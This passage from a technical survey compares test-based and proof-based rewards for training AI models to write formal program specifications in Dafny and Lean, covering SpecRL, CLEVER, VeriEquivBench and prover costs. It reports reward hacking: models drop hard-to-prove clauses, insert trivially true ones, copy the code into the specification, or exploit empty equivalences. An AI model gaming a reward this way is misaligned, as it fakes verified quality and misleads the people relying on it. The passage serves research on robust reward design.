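The table gives results for single attempts on 512 held-out programs. The first figure in each cell is the share of specifications that verified, and the second is the share that were provably at least as strong as the reference.

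| Model | Fine-tuning only | Syntax and verification rewards | Implication reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 7B | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

With the verification reward, the smallest model gained 59 percentage points in verification but less than 3 in strength. The training curves also show strength falling during training. The models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add trivially true ones, such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `|rpn| == 0 ==> true`. A filter that checks only for `ensures true` would miss both. Adding the implication reward lowered the verification rate at every model size but raised strength substantially.

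One program searches a grid for the letter "p". The reference specification requires the returned position to lie inside the grid and contain a "p". The specification from the model trained on verification requires only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the size of the grid. The one from the model trained with the implication reward also covers grids without the letter, allowing the answer (−1, −1) only if no "p" is present. The researchers call this specification strictly stronger than the reference. But as printed, its clauses apply only when both coordinates are −1 or neither is, so it accepts (−1, 3) for any grid. One negative test with that answer would detect the error.

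The improvement carried over to harder programs, but success rates were low. On 300 programs from DafnyComp, the 14B model trained with the implication reward verified 14.0% of its specifications, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone. The share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, or from roughly 14 programs to 23, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 63.8%.

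A model trained with the implication reward can also go beyond its references. The researchers sampled 128 answers per program, and for about 8% of programs they found at least one postcondition that did not follow from the fine-tuned model's postconditions combined. But the reward stops rising once a specification is as strong as its reference, which may partly explain why SpecRL did better when Huang and colleagues compared the two.

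### Equivalence to a hidden specification

Requiring equivalence would also penalise a specification for being stronger than the reference. In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks based on Python problems, the model writes a specification from an English description without seeing the human-written one, then has to prove that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the human-written specification.

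Let $S(f, x)$ mean that program $f$ behaves as the model's specification requires on input $x$, and let $S^*$ be the human version. CLEVER asks for a proof that

$$\forall f.\;\big(\forall x.\; S(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\; S^*(f,x)\big)$$

In words, exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. This test can accept a useless specification if no program can satisfy the reference. Suppose somebody writing a reference for Max meant "if the array is non-empty, the result is its largest element" but wrote "the array is non-empty and the result is its largest element". No return value satisfies this for an empty array, so no program satisfies the reference on every input. No program satisfies the specification "false" either, so the two are equivalent under the theorem. A trainer who used the theorem as a reward would give "false" full marks on this task.

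This is a realistic worry. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that 15 of CLEVER's references confused "and" with "if". In two cases, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 proved an equivalence that held only because neither specification could be satisfied. The researchers suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input:

$$\forall f.\;\forall x.\; S(f,x) \leftrightarrow S^*(f,x)$$

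Under this version, "false" would no longer match the faulty reference for Max, because the two differ on non-empty arrays.

A more general problem is the quality of the references. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on the whole benchmark and found arguably wrong references for 80 of the 161 tasks. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a pitfall of writing in Lean, such as missing parentheses or subtraction that stops at zero. In 21, the reference described the wrong behaviour. Earlier random testing of the specifications had flagged only 18 tasks as defective, so trying to prove equivalence seems to be a good way to find faulty references, at least when an agent can explain why a proof fails.

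A reasonable specification can fail to match even a sound reference. For the 80 tasks whose references and helper definitions were sound, the Claude agent wrote a specification it judged valid for 78, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 65. The researchers inspected the agent's work and found its arguments reliable. Many of the differences came from ambiguity in the English descriptions. For example, one task asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

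Asking for more interpretations didn't help much. The agent wrote 290 candidate specifications for tasks it had not yet matched under the previous prompt, and only 15 proved equivalent to the reference. In a training run, earning this reward would therefore depend partly on guessing which interpretation of an ambiguous task the reference used. If the reference was wrong, the model would have to reproduce the mistake to earn the reward, unless it found an empty equivalence. The agents reproduced the mistake in three cases.

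### When code and specification determine each other

A trainer could avoid references altogether by checking that a specification describes the program exactly. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, do this in Dafny with two proofs. One is ordinary verification, which shows that the program meets the specification. For the other, they generate a small method that works as follows:

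1. It chooses an arbitrary output.
2. It assumes that this output satisfies the specification.
3. It calls the original program on the same input.
4. It asserts that the two outputs are equal, which Dafny then tries to prove.

If a program returns the larger of two integers $a$ and $b$, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least $a$, the proof in step 4 fails. For $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the arbitrary output could be 100.

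Dafny uses only a method's specification when it checks a call, so step 4 in effect tests whether the specification allows a single output. The step therefore rejects any specification that deliberately allows several. For example, the postcondition of one existing Dafny method, which collects the even numbers in an array, requires the right numbers but not their order, so it fails the check. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user cares about the order. The researchers found that only 43% of DafnyBench, 61% of CloverBench and 76% of DafnySynthesis pass. Some of the failures are due to real gaps in the specifications, but others may occur because the specification leaves a choice open on purpose or because Dafny could not find a proof.

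This score does not stop the specification from copying the code. In one example, the task was to count the valid ways to arrange $n$ players in a tournament. The generated program instead returned $2^{n-1}$, the number of possible sequences of match results. The specification required exactly that value, so the two matched even though the program answered the wrong question. The program also passed 85% of the tests that a model wrote for the problem, so weak tests would not have been a reliable safeguard either.

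Zeng and colleagues add a check against the original request, in which Grok-4 translates the specification into English and Claude 4 judges whether the translation matches the task. This should catch a specification that copies the wrong algorithm, but one that copies a correct algorithm could still pass. The published example is weak evidence that the judge works. Claude gave the tournament specification a very low score, but its explanation is about ski-resort revenues and apparently belongs to a different problem.

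The extra check matters because models can exploit the score. GPT-5 produced matching code and specifications for 2.65% of Zeng and colleagues' new synthetic problems, the highest rate of the three proprietary models tested, but many of these pairs solved a simplified task. Claude 4 Sonnet had no fully successful answers on these problems, compared with 75.81% on CloverBench. Both models are now well out of date.

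One way to make copying less useful is to ban recursive definitions, as Zeng and colleagues did when generating their own reference specifications. This rule would have excluded the tournament specification, which defined powers of two recursively, but it would also exclude some good specifications. Ye and colleagues instead require a proof that the model's program meets VERINA's human-reviewed reference specification. A model then gains nothing by writing a program and specification that merely match each other, but this brings back the need for references.

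The matching score would also have been a poor training reward for the models of the time. Zeng and colleagues trained a 14B model to improve on deliberately incomplete specifications. It succeeded on 54% of the validation set, but almost none of its specifications determined the program's output. If the model had received a yes-or-no reward for determining the output, most GRPO groups would have contained only failures.

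### What a failed proof means

If a specification accepts an output that a reliable label marks as wrong, the specification is faulty. A failed proof search doesn't show this, because the statement may be true but too hard to prove.

A proof can fail only because of how the specification is worded. In one program from VeriEquivBench, a precondition required every value in a list of queries to be a valid position in another list. Dafny could not use this to show that a particular query was in range, so verification failed. Rewriting the condition in terms of the query's position ("for every $i$, query $i$ is valid") fixed the problem. A reward for verification would have treated the original specification as a failure, even though both versions mean the same thing.

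Other true statements may be too hard to prove however they are worded. One CLEVER task involves the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$. Proving that a program for the task always meets its specification essentially requires proving the famous, still unproven conjecture that every such sequence reaches 1. But a test on the starting number 6 takes only a few steps.

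Trying to prove a statement's negation as well can settle some uncertain cases. EasyProver, described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, does this for every statement. A checked refutation gives a definite reason to withhold a reward.

Proof searches that end without a result are expensive. A typical proof attempt by Sosso and colleagues' Claude agent cost $1.17, while one that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11. Early in training, when many specifications are wrong, a trainer could spend most of the proving budget on attempts that produce no useful verdict.

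### How well AI systems now prove programs correct

When Ye and colleagues introduced VERINA in 2025, the best general-purpose model proved only 4.9% of the benchmark's programs correct in one attempt. A specialised prover managed 11.2%, and repeated attempts with error messages reached 20.1%. The researchers relied so heavily on tests because these rates were low, but the rates no longer reflect what AI can do.

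By October 2026, EasyProver had settled all 189 VERINA tasks, proving each statement or showing that it was false. It used an existing frontier model without further training. Its developers then built a harder set from Rust programs translated into Lean, where proofs must handle details such as integer overflow and loops that update data in place. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements from that set within 30 minutes each. The rest may include false statements, since the developers deliberately put some in the set.

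*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Asymptotic, translates existing Rust solutions and specifications for 1,007 programming-contest problems into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In the original VeriContest paper, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.95% of the problems in a single attempt in Verus. Opus worked in Lean and could test and revise its proofs, so the model alone doesn't explain the difference.

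Cheaper models can do much of this work. A second run gave each theorem to GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus only when Luna failed. It again proved all 1,325 theorems, at a recorded cost of $643, but the median time rose to 32 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample at about $0.40 each. A model still needs some minimum ability, though, as the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts.

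Results are also strong outside contest problems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports first-attempt success rates of 73% to 79% on lemmas from three large projects in the proof assistant Coq. Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports success rates of roughly 59% to 75% on VERINA for this combined task, depending on the model and method. It also notes that agents sometimes meet a specification with an exponential-time program. The proof is still valid because the specification doesn't limit running time.

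### Comparing the rewards

| | Test-based reward | Proof-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | only those in the tests | every input the statement covers |
| Need for a reference | labelled cases, often from a working program | none for checks against code; a reference specification for implication or equivalence |
| Partial credit | easy, as the share of cases passed | usually none, though a trainer can score separate clauses or proof obligations |
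| Time per check | about a second per program in SpecRL | about twice the test time for verification in SpecRL; minutes for an agent writing Lean proofs |
| Specifications it can score | those a computer can evaluate on the test cases | also those with ghost functions or unbounded quantifiers, if the prover succeeds |
| Meaning of a failed check | a counterexample, if the label and the test harness are right | a false statement, or a true one without a proof |
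| Typical exploit | fitting the tested cases | weak or empty specifications, or copying the code |

The strongest argument for proofs is that tests almost never detect some faults. A comparison with a good reference would have caught the 72 overly strong postconditions that Wang and colleagues' tests all missed. Proofs also apply to more specifications. When Serbanuta and colleagues tried to test their 1,007 translated specifications, 134 contained a quantifier that the check could not enumerate and another 169 had test suites that did not finish, together 30% of the total.

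Tests would keep another advantage even if provers improved, because they can include information about what people wanted, such as the verdicts of a contest site's judges. A better prover cannot correct a wrong specification or reference. In Max Tan's MIT thesis, for example, one program always returned 0 and still provably met its contract. Before relying on the proofs, Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to check 658 of their translated specifications and reviewed the others separately.

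Tests are still cheaper than proofs for training, even at 2026 prices. SpecRL sampled about 700,000 specifications over a full run. Having an agent write a Lean proof for each one at $0.40 would cost about $280,000, whereas generating all of SpecRL's tests cost about $250. The difference would be smaller for a verifier like Dafny, which runs automatically on whatever hints the model supplies.

The two rewards work well together because they fail in different cases. SpecRL combines verification with negative tests, and VERINA's evaluator tries a proof before falling back on tests. Trying the proof first made sense for a benchmark because a proof gives the strongest available verdict. For training, it is probably better now to run the tests first, discard any specification with a counterexample, and attempt proofs only for the rest.

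When proofs take less compute, it also becomes practical to use a separate, stronger model as the prover. The model being trained would then write only the specification, so a missing loop invariant would no longer lower its reward. EasyProver's developers designed their harder set of tasks to support this setup but have not yet reported a training run that uses it.
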